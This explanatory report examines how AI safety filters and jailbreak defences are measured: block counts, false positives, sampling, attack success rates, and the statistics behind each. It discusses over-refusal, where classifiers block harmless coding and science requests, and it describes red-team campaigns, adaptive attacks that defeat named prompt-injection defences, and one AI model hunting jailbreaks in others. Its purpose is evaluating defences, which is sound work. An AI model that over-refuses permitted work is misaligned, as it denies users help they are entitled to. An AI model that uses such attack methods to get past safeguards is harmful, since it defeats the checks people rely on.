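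Safeguards that block misuse also make the models less useful to honest users. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier it trained to stop the Amazon technique flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It does not recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th. People do not build weapons by answering exam questions, so nearly all of that drop brought no safety benefit.

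A margin that stops a thousand harmless requests may be worth it if one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe, particularly when the user gets an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. But with such a margin, a high block count may reflect a company's caution more than the number of attackers. The margin also complicates the term "false positive". In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Under that definition, a company could lower its false positive rate by declaring that it had meant to block more.

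Companies disagree on whether a higher block rate is better. Netskope treats more blocks as a sign of effectiveness. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had improved its safeguards, it meant that users would trigger them less often, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that blocks fell again two months later. In Anthropic's early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

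As with the earlier 85% cut in diverted biology requests, the fall in blocks is no evidence for the claim, though the claim may well be true. In the worked example, a 55% cut would take the old filter from 5,895 blocks to about 2,650, and the dashboard would show the same total whichever requests were no longer blocked. Recall would stay at 90% if the whole cut came from harmless requests, but would drop to about 40% if the cut fell evenly on harmful and harmless requests.

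### Planting known cases

The most direct way to find out what a filter misses is to send it requests already known to be harmful. For example, a tester writes 200 harmful requests, sends them through ordinary accounts at unpredictable times, and counts how many the filter stops. If it stops 180, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 94%. Two hundred requests are enough for a usable estimate because all of them are harmful. In ordinary traffic, the tester might have to read 200,000 requests to find that many harmful ones.

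Harmless test cases are as useful as planted attacks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an independent test, put academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and recorded how often the classifier blocked them, using the weaker Opus 4.8 for comparison. According to the study, its rates are a snapshot, because Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. Results from planted attacks are also a snapshot, so a company should repeat the attacks on a schedule and after every change. It should also subtract the blocked ones from the block count it reports.

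Planted cases include only attacks that people have thought of. A filter might stop all 200 because its developers trained it on similar examples. The estimate is sound for requests like the planted ones, but real attackers have good reason to send different ones.

### Sampling what the filter allowed

Sampling real traffic avoids this problem. The company draws a random sample of the requests the filter allowed, has reviewers label each one harmful or harmless, and scales up the result to estimate how many harmful requests the filter missed. The estimate can include attacks that nobody at the company had imagined, provided reviewers recognise them.

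Misses are rare, which makes them hard to find by sampling. The old filter in the example let through 994,105 requests, of which 100 were harmful. A random sample of 10,000 allowed requests would contain about one harmful request on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. A manager with one of those samples could truthfully report "we checked 10,000 allowed requests and found no harm", which would sound very reassuring.

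A simple rule shows how reassuring it should be. Let *q* be the true share of harmful requests among those allowed. The chance that one randomly chosen request is harmless is 1 − *q*, so the chance that all *n* requests in a sample are harmless is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the largest *q* that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*. So *nq* ≈ 3, and

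*q* ≈ 3/*n*.

If no events occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with no events would occur less than 5% of the time.

If a sample of 10,000 allowed requests contains no harmful ones, the upper bound on the harmful share is 3 in 10,000, or about 300 misses among all 994,105 allowed requests. Since the filter caught 900 harmful requests, its recall could be as low as 900 out of 1,200, or 75%. Finding a single harmful request in the sample would raise the upper bound to about 4.7 in 10,000, and recall could then be as low as 66%.

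The sample is still worth taking, because it would have exposed the new filter's poor protection. That filter let through 550 harmful requests, so a sample of 10,000 allowed requests would contain five or six on average, and the chance of finding none is about 0.4%. A sample of this size can detect a collapse in protection, but it is too small to confirm that protection is excellent. To show that the old filter's recall is at least 90%, reviewers would need to read about 30,000 allowed requests and find none harmful, which would take 250 hours at thirty seconds each. They would probably still find some, because a filter with exactly 90% recall would leave about three harmful requests in a sample that large.

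Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading a larger share of the requests that scored just below the blocking threshold, where misses are more likely, and weighting the results so that each group counts in proportion to its size. They must also read some low-scoring requests, because the classifier can score a well-disguised attack as safe. The Fable 5.1 card shows how easily a sample can leave out such attacks. Anthropic measured block rates on searches for security flaws using traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so the results show how the classifiers treat requests that the probes notice, but not requests that the probes miss.

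Sampling also requires the company to keep the traffic and be allowed to read it. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar or greater capability for 30 days, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives. Some business customers have good confidentiality reasons for wanting their AI supplier to retain nothing. A supplier that agrees to this can still count blocks, but it can't go back and look for what it missed.

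### Prevalence on social platforms

Social media companies faced the same problem earlier and developed a measure for it. Since 2018, Facebook has published estimates of prevalence, the share of content views that are of rule-breaking material, based on a sample of views labeled by reviewers. For the third quarter of 2020, it estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate, which it estimated at 16 to 18 per 10,000 views for the last quarter of 2020.

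Prevalence measures the harmful content that remains after the controls have acted. Because it counts views, it gives more weight to a post that a million people saw than to one that nobody read. An equivalent for an AI system would be the share of delivered answers or completed actions that were harmful, with more weight on serious harms.

Facebook's history also shows why the other percentages can't replace it. In the same quarter of 2020, the company reported that its systems had found about 95% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained. That was a share of what Facebook removed, so posts it never noticed didn't count. The figure could be accurate even if the company acted on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the platform, as estimated in internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021.

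The method works well for fairly common harms, such as bad refunds or leaked customer details, but poorly for the rarest and worst ones. If one request in fifty million is a real attempt to get help with a biological weapon, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none, whether the filter stops all such requests or lets every one through. For those harms, nearly all the evidence has to come from planted cases and deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.

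### When the labels are wrong

Everything so far assumes that reviewers label requests correctly, but they sometimes make mistakes. Because misses are so rare, even a small error rate matters. Suppose reviewers wrongly label one harmless request in a thousand as harmful. In a sample of 10,000 requests allowed by the old filter, they would report about eleven misses, but ten of those would be harmless requests. The old filter would look worse than the new one really is. This is easy to fix, because a second reviewer has to check only the eleven reported misses.

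Reviewers can also label harmful requests harmless, and this error is harder to notice because nobody rechecks thousands of requests labelled harmless. If reviewers recognise only 70% of harmful requests, the upper bound on misses after a clean sample of 10,000 rises from 300 to about 430, and the old filter's recall could be as low as 68%. A company can estimate this error by planting known harmful requests in the reviewers' queue.

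Companies increasingly use language models as the reviewers. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic did so to measure defensive work and searches for security flaws. A model can label far more requests than people can, and fewer employees have to read customers' conversations. NVIDIA recommends running such a judge several times on the same data to look for inconsistencies, and having people check a subset of its labels for each policy. Repeated runs won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, though. A disguised request that got past the filter may also get past the judge, especially if the two are similar models, and the estimate will then omit it.

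Some requests can't be labelled correctly from their text alone. Anthropic notes that a legitimate security test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A reviewer looking at a request to break into a server usually can't see either, so two careful reviewers may disagree about it. If two companies have the same filter and the same traffic, the one that tells reviewers to treat such cases as harmless will report fewer misses than the one that tells them to treat such cases as harmful.

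## Does a low attack success rate mean a safeguard is strong?

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that get past a system's safeguards in a test. A low rate means the safeguards withstood the attacks in that test, but it is a poor guide to how they would do against someone who studies them and keeps adjusting their attacks. Researchers who attacked published defences this way raised several success rates from near zero to above 90%.

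The attack success rate is close to the share of attacks that a filter misses, which is one minus its recall. If a filter catches 90% of a set of planted attacks, at most 10% can succeed. The rate may be lower because the model may refuse some of the requests that the filter missed.

### How testers produce the number

Testers choose the goals, the attacks, the number of tries and the grader that decides what counts as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two rates are comparable only if both accurately estimate the same quantity. They say people often compare attack success rates that measure different things, which is like calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

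Some attackers' goals, such as getting instructions for a weapon or a fraudulent refund, are much easier to achieve than others. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) tested 39 language models in *AILuminate Security* and found that, before any attack, the models gave unacceptable answers to 11% of requests in the hate category and 41% of those in the sexual content category. Switching from one category to the other would therefore change the result even if the safeguards stayed the same. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. That is a sensible place to start, but a good score on it is not evidence that a bank's agent will refuse to issue a fraudulent refund.

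The attack success rate also depends on the mix of attacks tested. If a test consists of two attacks that each work 60% of the time, the success rate is 60%. Adding eight attacks that never work lowers the rate to 12%, although a sensible attacker would still use one of the first two and succeed 60% of the time. Goel and colleagues gave every tactic equal weight and acknowledge that the weaker tactics dampened the effect of the stronger ones in their results.

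Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, to avoid rewarding a model that refuses everything. It gives more weight to the refusals of harmful requests.

### One try or a hundred

Suppose each try at a goal has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, if *p* is the chance per try and *n* the number of tries, the chance of at least one success is

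1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A supplier could therefore describe the same safeguard with a rate of 1% or 63%, depending on whether it counted attempts or goals.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a security company's public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt works. For chemical-weapons requests in early December 2026, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 100 would work is 76% for Astra and 99.7% for Neon. Neon's risk is therefore about four times Astra's for one attempt, but only about 1.3 times Astra's for 100.

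Tries are not independent, partly because some goals are harder than others, so these figures are not forecasts. An average success rate of 1% could mean that attacks always succeed on one goal in a hundred and never on the other 99. Making 100 tries at each goal would then still achieve only 1% of them. If half the goals were impossible and the rest had a 2% chance per try, 100 tries would achieve about 43%. With the average fixed at 1%, any such variation brings the result below the 63% expected if all goals were equally hard. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated the chance of success separately for each of 100 harmful prompts. The distribution of these chances depended heavily on how much randomness the model's settings allowed, even where the average hardly changed. Two tests with the same success rate for single tries could therefore give very different rates for repeated ones.

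An attacker who sees why one request failed, however, can write a better one, so the fiftieth try may be far more likely to succeed than the first. Operators can limit the number of tries by banning accounts after a run of suspicious requests.

Contest totals published by Gray Swan show that real attack attempts are far from independent. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them broke a model. If each message had independently had a 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever broke a model, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. Many of the others probably gave up early, but skill must also have varied a great deal, so the 2.8% average doesn't describe the success rate of either beginners or experts.

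### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Testers usually have another AI model grade the answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) checked four such graders against 596 answers that people had labelled. One grader, a classifier trained for the job, caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The other three were general chat models, which caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers.

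The effect on the success rate follows from the definitions of recall and precision:

reported rate = true rate × recall ÷ precision.

If half of the 596 answers were harmful, the measured attack success rate would be 58% with the classifier as grader and between 3% and 4% with the least sensitive chat model. A company could make its safeguards look more than ten times as strong by changing the grader, perhaps without realising it.

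Graders can also make safeguards look worse than they are. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers that four open models had given and one automated grader had marked as harmful. On average, other automated graders were only slightly better than chance at identifying which answers were actually harmful. This result overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the sample excluded the plain refusals that any grader can recognise. A more general problem arises with attacks that make up to 10,000 attempts at each goal. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, and its errors are independent, 10,000 attempts are almost certain to produce a false alarm, so the attack would appear to succeed even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

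People need to check a sample of the grader's decisions, as with models that review a filter's traffic, and the tester should publish the grader's error rates with the result.

Even when the grader makes no mistakes, an attack success rate depends on how success is defined. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed in practice. A success rate defined this way counts useless and dangerous answers alike. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a finer scale that would grade a jailbreak by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the technique works and how easy it is to use, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

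### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops industry benchmarks, has tried to standardise all these choices. Goel and colleagues presented version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. Testers send a model 1,200 harmful requests in 12 categories and grade the answers. They then rewrite every request using each of a set of known jailbreak tactics and grade the new answers with the same grader. The difference between the two scores is the "Resilience Gap". Across the 39 text models, the average share of acceptable answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, and 35 models received a lower grade under attack.

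Measuring each model before and after the attacks is a good design because it separates their effect from the model's ordinary behaviour. But it works only if the grader is equally accurate both times, and here it probably wasn't. When Goel and colleagues tested the grader on a small set of answers with known labels, including answers to attack prompts, it passed 17.1% of the unacceptable answers and failed 29.7% of the acceptable ones. At those rates a perfectly safe model would score only 70.3%, yet the average score before the attacks was about 80%, so the grader must have made fewer mistakes on the plain requests. If the published error rates hold for the attacked requests, a measured score of 60% corresponds to a true score of about 81%, and much of the drop in scores after the attacks could be grader error.

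MLCommons's guide to the benchmark describes the grader's error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". The test covers only single exchanges in English, and MLCommons anonymised the results, so a buyer cannot look up a particular model. Goel and colleagues write that the benchmark is not a risk assessment, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, and that results depend critically on the choice of tactics. A grade of "Good" means that a model gave unacceptable answers between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as a reference model, which may itself give many.

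MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. In February it instead published version 0.7, a method for classifying attacks by how they work, and stated explicitly that this was not a benchmark release (MLCommons, 2026). In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that they gave no scores because nobody had yet measured how the grader's accuracy varied between types of attack, so the results could not support strong claims about robustness. They also warn that a model may seem more robust than before only because the set of attacks changed. The MLCommons product page still presents version 0.5 as a draft.

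### When the attacker adapts

The MLCommons benchmark is a static test, meaning the attacks do not change in response to the defence. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the defence reacts and revises the attack until it works or the budget runs out.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Automated adaptive attacks produced the following results.

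| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
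| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

In a standard test using fixed attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. Those figures may well have been accurate for the attacks used. But developers often train or tune such defences on known attacks, so testing them on similar ones mainly shows that the defences work against the kinds of attack they were built to stop.

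Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who had limited information about the defences. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the participants collectively beat every one, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so grader error does not explain the results.

The attackers had advantages that many real attackers lack. They had large computing budgets, and when attacking the filters they could see how confident each filter was that a request was hostile. Nasr and colleagues defend this by saying they wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. The researchers also tested different defences in different ways, so PIGuard's 71% is not proof that it is the strongest of the twelve.

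He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found the same pattern with less dramatic numbers. They tested seven of the twelve defences on two small open models acting as agents. For each defence, they compared the most successful static attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate of these attacks rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had done well on the static test, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose by 11.5 percentage points.

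Some of that rise may not be due to adaptation. The static test had 420 cases, but adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so the researchers ran them on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. With so few cases, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%. He and colleagues were also arguing for their own defence, which kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10%. By their own argument, that figure needs testing by attackers who want to break the defence.

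The two studies differ on how badly the defences performed. MetaSecAlign let through 96% of attacks in the first and no more than 50% in the second. The models, cases and attacks all differed, so neither figure is a fixed property of MetaSecAlign. The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill and budget as well as on the defence.

### Typical attackers and determined ones

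A security team might reasonably object that few attackers have the skills of a leading AI laboratory. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot probably copy a jailbreak from the internet and give up when it fails. A filter that stops them prevents harm, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. For a bank losing money to many small refund frauds, stopping common tricks may matter more than stopping the most skilled attackers.

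This objection is weaker for harms where a single success would be catastrophic. It also assumes that unskilled attackers can't use skilled attackers' methods, but a skilled attacker can publish a working jailbreak for anybody to use.

Static tests also let an engineer run the same attacks before and after every update, and a jump in the success rate is good evidence that the update broke something. They make systems easier to compare too, because every system faces the same attacks. Such comparisons can reveal large differences. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI reported that when it tested four developers' models under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke.

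Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those include, but runs open models without added filters. This comparison is fair for judging what an attacker would face, since anyone who downloads an open model can leave the filters out. It would mislead a bank that planned to run an open model behind its own filters.

Static tests also become less useful once their attacks are public, because developers can train against those attacks. The success rate then falls even if the system is no better at resisting new ones. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason, and MLCommons does not publish its attacks. Secrecy keeps a test useful for longer, but outsiders cannot judge whether the attacks were any good.

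The two kinds of test support different decisions.

| Decision | Static test | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a routine update | Well suited, if goals, attacks, tries and grader stay the same | Usually too slow and variable to repeat each time |
| Which of two products to buy | Useful for resistance to known attacks | Useful if both faced equally skilled attackers with equal budgets |
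| Whether to rely on the safeguard against a determined attacker | A high success rate is a reason not to; a low one settles little | The better evidence, though it can never prove that the safeguard is unbreakable |
| How much harm to expect | Not enough without data on how often people attack, and how | Not enough, for the same reason |

A board given a 1% attack success rate should therefore ask whether the attackers could adapt, and whether the 1% is a share of attempts or of the goals they were trying to achieve. If they could adapt and still failed, the result is stronger evidence the more effort they made. This is why some testers report the time or money needed to break a safeguard instead of a success rate.

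## What can be learned from how long or costly a safeguard is to break?

The effort needed to break a safeguard is useful for comparing it with other safeguards that similar people attacked under similar rules. It can't show that the safeguard is unbreakable, and modest differences in effort often come from chance or changes in the test.

Testers began measuring how much effort a safeguard takes to break because they were learning little from testing only whether it could be broken. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards for most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. All these systems would fail a yes-or-no test, although one took an expert ten minutes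 to break and another took most of a working day. Measuring the hours or dollars needed to break each system, or the flaws found per thousand queries, shows how they differ.

### Thousands of hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype with a red team, a group recruited to try to defeat the safeguards before real attackers do. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively took part, and set ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A participant could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten.

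The researchers estimate that the red team spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs calibrated against participants' self-reported hours, which they warn may be overstated. None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, too much for a usable product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more selective version for chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but they tested it with automated attacks, not human attackers. A board told of thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak and a 0.38-point rise in refusals could easily think both results came from the same system.

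In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of its safeguard that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all of Anthropic's eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. It estimated that the 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. All 13,960 users spent more than 10,000 hours. Anthropic could therefore truthfully have reported one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours or one in more than 10,000.

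Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems, including their own rebuild of the older design. They counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Because the four campaigns differed in size, their main measure was the number of these vulnerabilities per query. The ranges in the table assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a steady rate.

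| System | Serious flaws | Queries | Flaws per million queries | 95% range | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 0.050% |

In the two-stage system, a classifier that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate classifier. The final system replaces the first classifier with a check on the model's internal activity. The red team spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak.

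Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, in the like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which makes the improvement look nearly eightfold. The two figures are not comparable, because the 0.38% was a rise in refusals, measured on 5,000 conversations with a different version. That rise was also not statistically significant.

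### Two flaws against thirteen

The exchange classifier had less than half as many flaws per query as the older design, but the counts are so small that luck could explain the gap. Suppose the two systems were equally strong. The red team sent 226,000 of the combined 921,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so each of the 15 flaws had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The chance that two or fewer did so is

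0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

If the systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore occur about a quarter of the time. A result at least as favourable as the final system's single flaw would occur about 15% of the time.

Pooling the three newer systems gives firmer evidence. Together they had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, and a split that favourable would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time if they were no stronger than the older system. This is moderate evidence that the newer designs as a group are stronger, but it doesn't show which of them is best. At these rates, testers would need to send roughly two million queries to each of two systems to have an 80% chance of detecting that one has half the flaw rate of the other.

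These calculations make the comparison look more reliable than it is because they treat queries as independent. Someone who finds one flaw may soon find a related one, and this clustering makes lopsided results more common even when the systems are equally strong.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the two-stage and final systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some participants may therefore not have reported partial successes, which would lower the count of serious flaws. Anthropic also stopped deducting queries from participants' credits, so people may have sent more queries for each flaw they found. Participants now had practice questions and the marking schemes for them, which worked against the newer systems. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

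Systems can also rank differently by hours than by queries. The two-stage system had the same flaw rate per query as the exchange classifier, but participants found its flaws faster, in 33 hours on average. A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can usually find one that shows improvement.

### What 1,700 hours without a universal jailbreak can prove

Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the discovery rate of 3 per 1,736 hours, or about one every 580 hours. The result is therefore consistent with a system that seven similar testers, working full-time, would break in about two weeks on average.

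The prototype went 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak, but the true rate could still have been as high as about one every 1,600 hours. At that rate, finding one after 3,700 hours in the public demonstration would not have been surprising, even if the classifiers were as strong as before.

The bound is also valid only if hours are interchangeable, and they aren't. The prototype's 183 active participants averaged about 26 hours each. In the later campaigns, the person who found the only universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier needed 100 hours. If most people stop after about 26 hours, a campaign can total thousands of hours and still miss an attack that takes one person 100 hours to find.

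The attackers' skill matters even more. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty participants had found none in 569,000 queries, which would represent about 5,000 hours at the pace of the final campaign, nearly three times the effort spent on the final system. Their failure did not show that a better-equipped group would also fail. The researchers report no equivalent expert attempt on the final system, so its clean record comes from the kind of test that the two-stage system had also passed.

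### From ten minutes to seven hours

The AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to break safeguards, which removes some of the variation in skill. For two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. Once found, the jailbreaks worked about equally well.

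This is good evidence that the later system was harder to break, but it covers only one pair of systems. The institute found less progress for some other systems and for requests outside biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's testing, Davies (2025) calls time to break "a pretty rough metric" and gives examples of how much it varies. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for recent models from different developers ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. A board told that a model takes hours to break also needs to know which requests that figure applies to.

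The 40-fold figure also compares two different tasks. The expert used a public attack on the earlier system but had to invent one for the later system. Blocking the public attack alone would have forced the expert to invent a new one, so some of the increase may reflect that one fix rather than a generally stronger system. The time needed can also drop back to minutes if someone publishes the new jailbreak.

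The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* repeats the institute's caveat about the figure: "Model compliance may not be indicative of risk." The experts measured how long it took to make the model comply with requests it should refuse. They did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. Estimating risk from effort therefore requires further evidence about attackers and what they could do with a successful jailbreak.

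The institute said it aimed to publish regular editions of the report. The 40-fold figure compares systems from 2024 and 2025, so it is weak evidence about models on sale in late 2026.

### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures in dollars how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly public techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 of them at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced red-teamer. They also wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

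Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers first tested each attack on 8 goals per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half were tested on 24 more, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the goals in any one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
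|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is far too large to be luck. The dollar figures need more care.

For a model that broke, the average cost is the money spent testing it divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For a model that didn't break, this would mean dividing by zero, so Timm and colleagues calculate a lower bound. In outline,

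cost = price per attempt × attempts per attack × attacks tried before one succeeds.

The price per attempt is based on what the developer charges to use the model. An attacker needs to try each attack several times to know that it works reliably. The researchers assume 8 attempts to screen an attack, and 103 in total to confirm one that passes the screening. They also adjust for near-duplicate attacks, which give the attacker fewer distinct chances of success.

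The last term comes from the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the share that would succeed is probably no higher than 3 in 1,000. An attacker drawing from the same collection would then need at least 333 tries on average to find one that works. Multiplying this by the other terms gives the published bound of about $14,200.

That bound is an average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 3 in 1,000 attacks worked, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of succeeding after spending a tenth of that amount.

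The bound also depends more on the size of the test than on the strength of the model. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which they found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology. A test with ten times as many attacks and no successes would raise the bound roughly tenfold with the same safeguards. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might cost $15,000 to break or $15 million, and the leaderboard would show the same bound either way. A developer could also raise the cost of breaking its model by charging more per query.

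The estimates for the broken models also depend on the method used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. In their technical report, Timm and colleagues estimate $206 for the same model and domain, using a method that accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. The announcement also describes a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested". That claim goes further than the technical results, in which no attack on Grok 4.5 was universal in biology.

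The strong result in biology may be partly due to the automated grader missing harmful answers. When tested on 600 answers labelled by people, it missed 24% of the harmful ones overall and 33% in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biological goal would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses are unlikely to be that even, but for Grok and Gemini, the absence of universal jailbreaks in biology is still weaker evidence than it looks. The grader probably doesn't explain the clean records of the two strongest models, because people also read 200 answers from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models and found no successful jailbreaks.

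FAR.AI uses the results to support a "Minimal Standard", under which a model should resist readily available jailbreaks in these five domains. Failing shows that a model is vulnerable to attacks that other developers already block. Passing is much less informative, because the attacks are static. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave also says explicitly that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

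A different test found weaknesses in one of the unbroken models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes how one AI model searched for jailbreaks of others, with no human expert involved. Within days it found successful attacks on Fable 5. The attacks did not have to be universal, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's result, but they show that a board should infer little from the word "unbroken".

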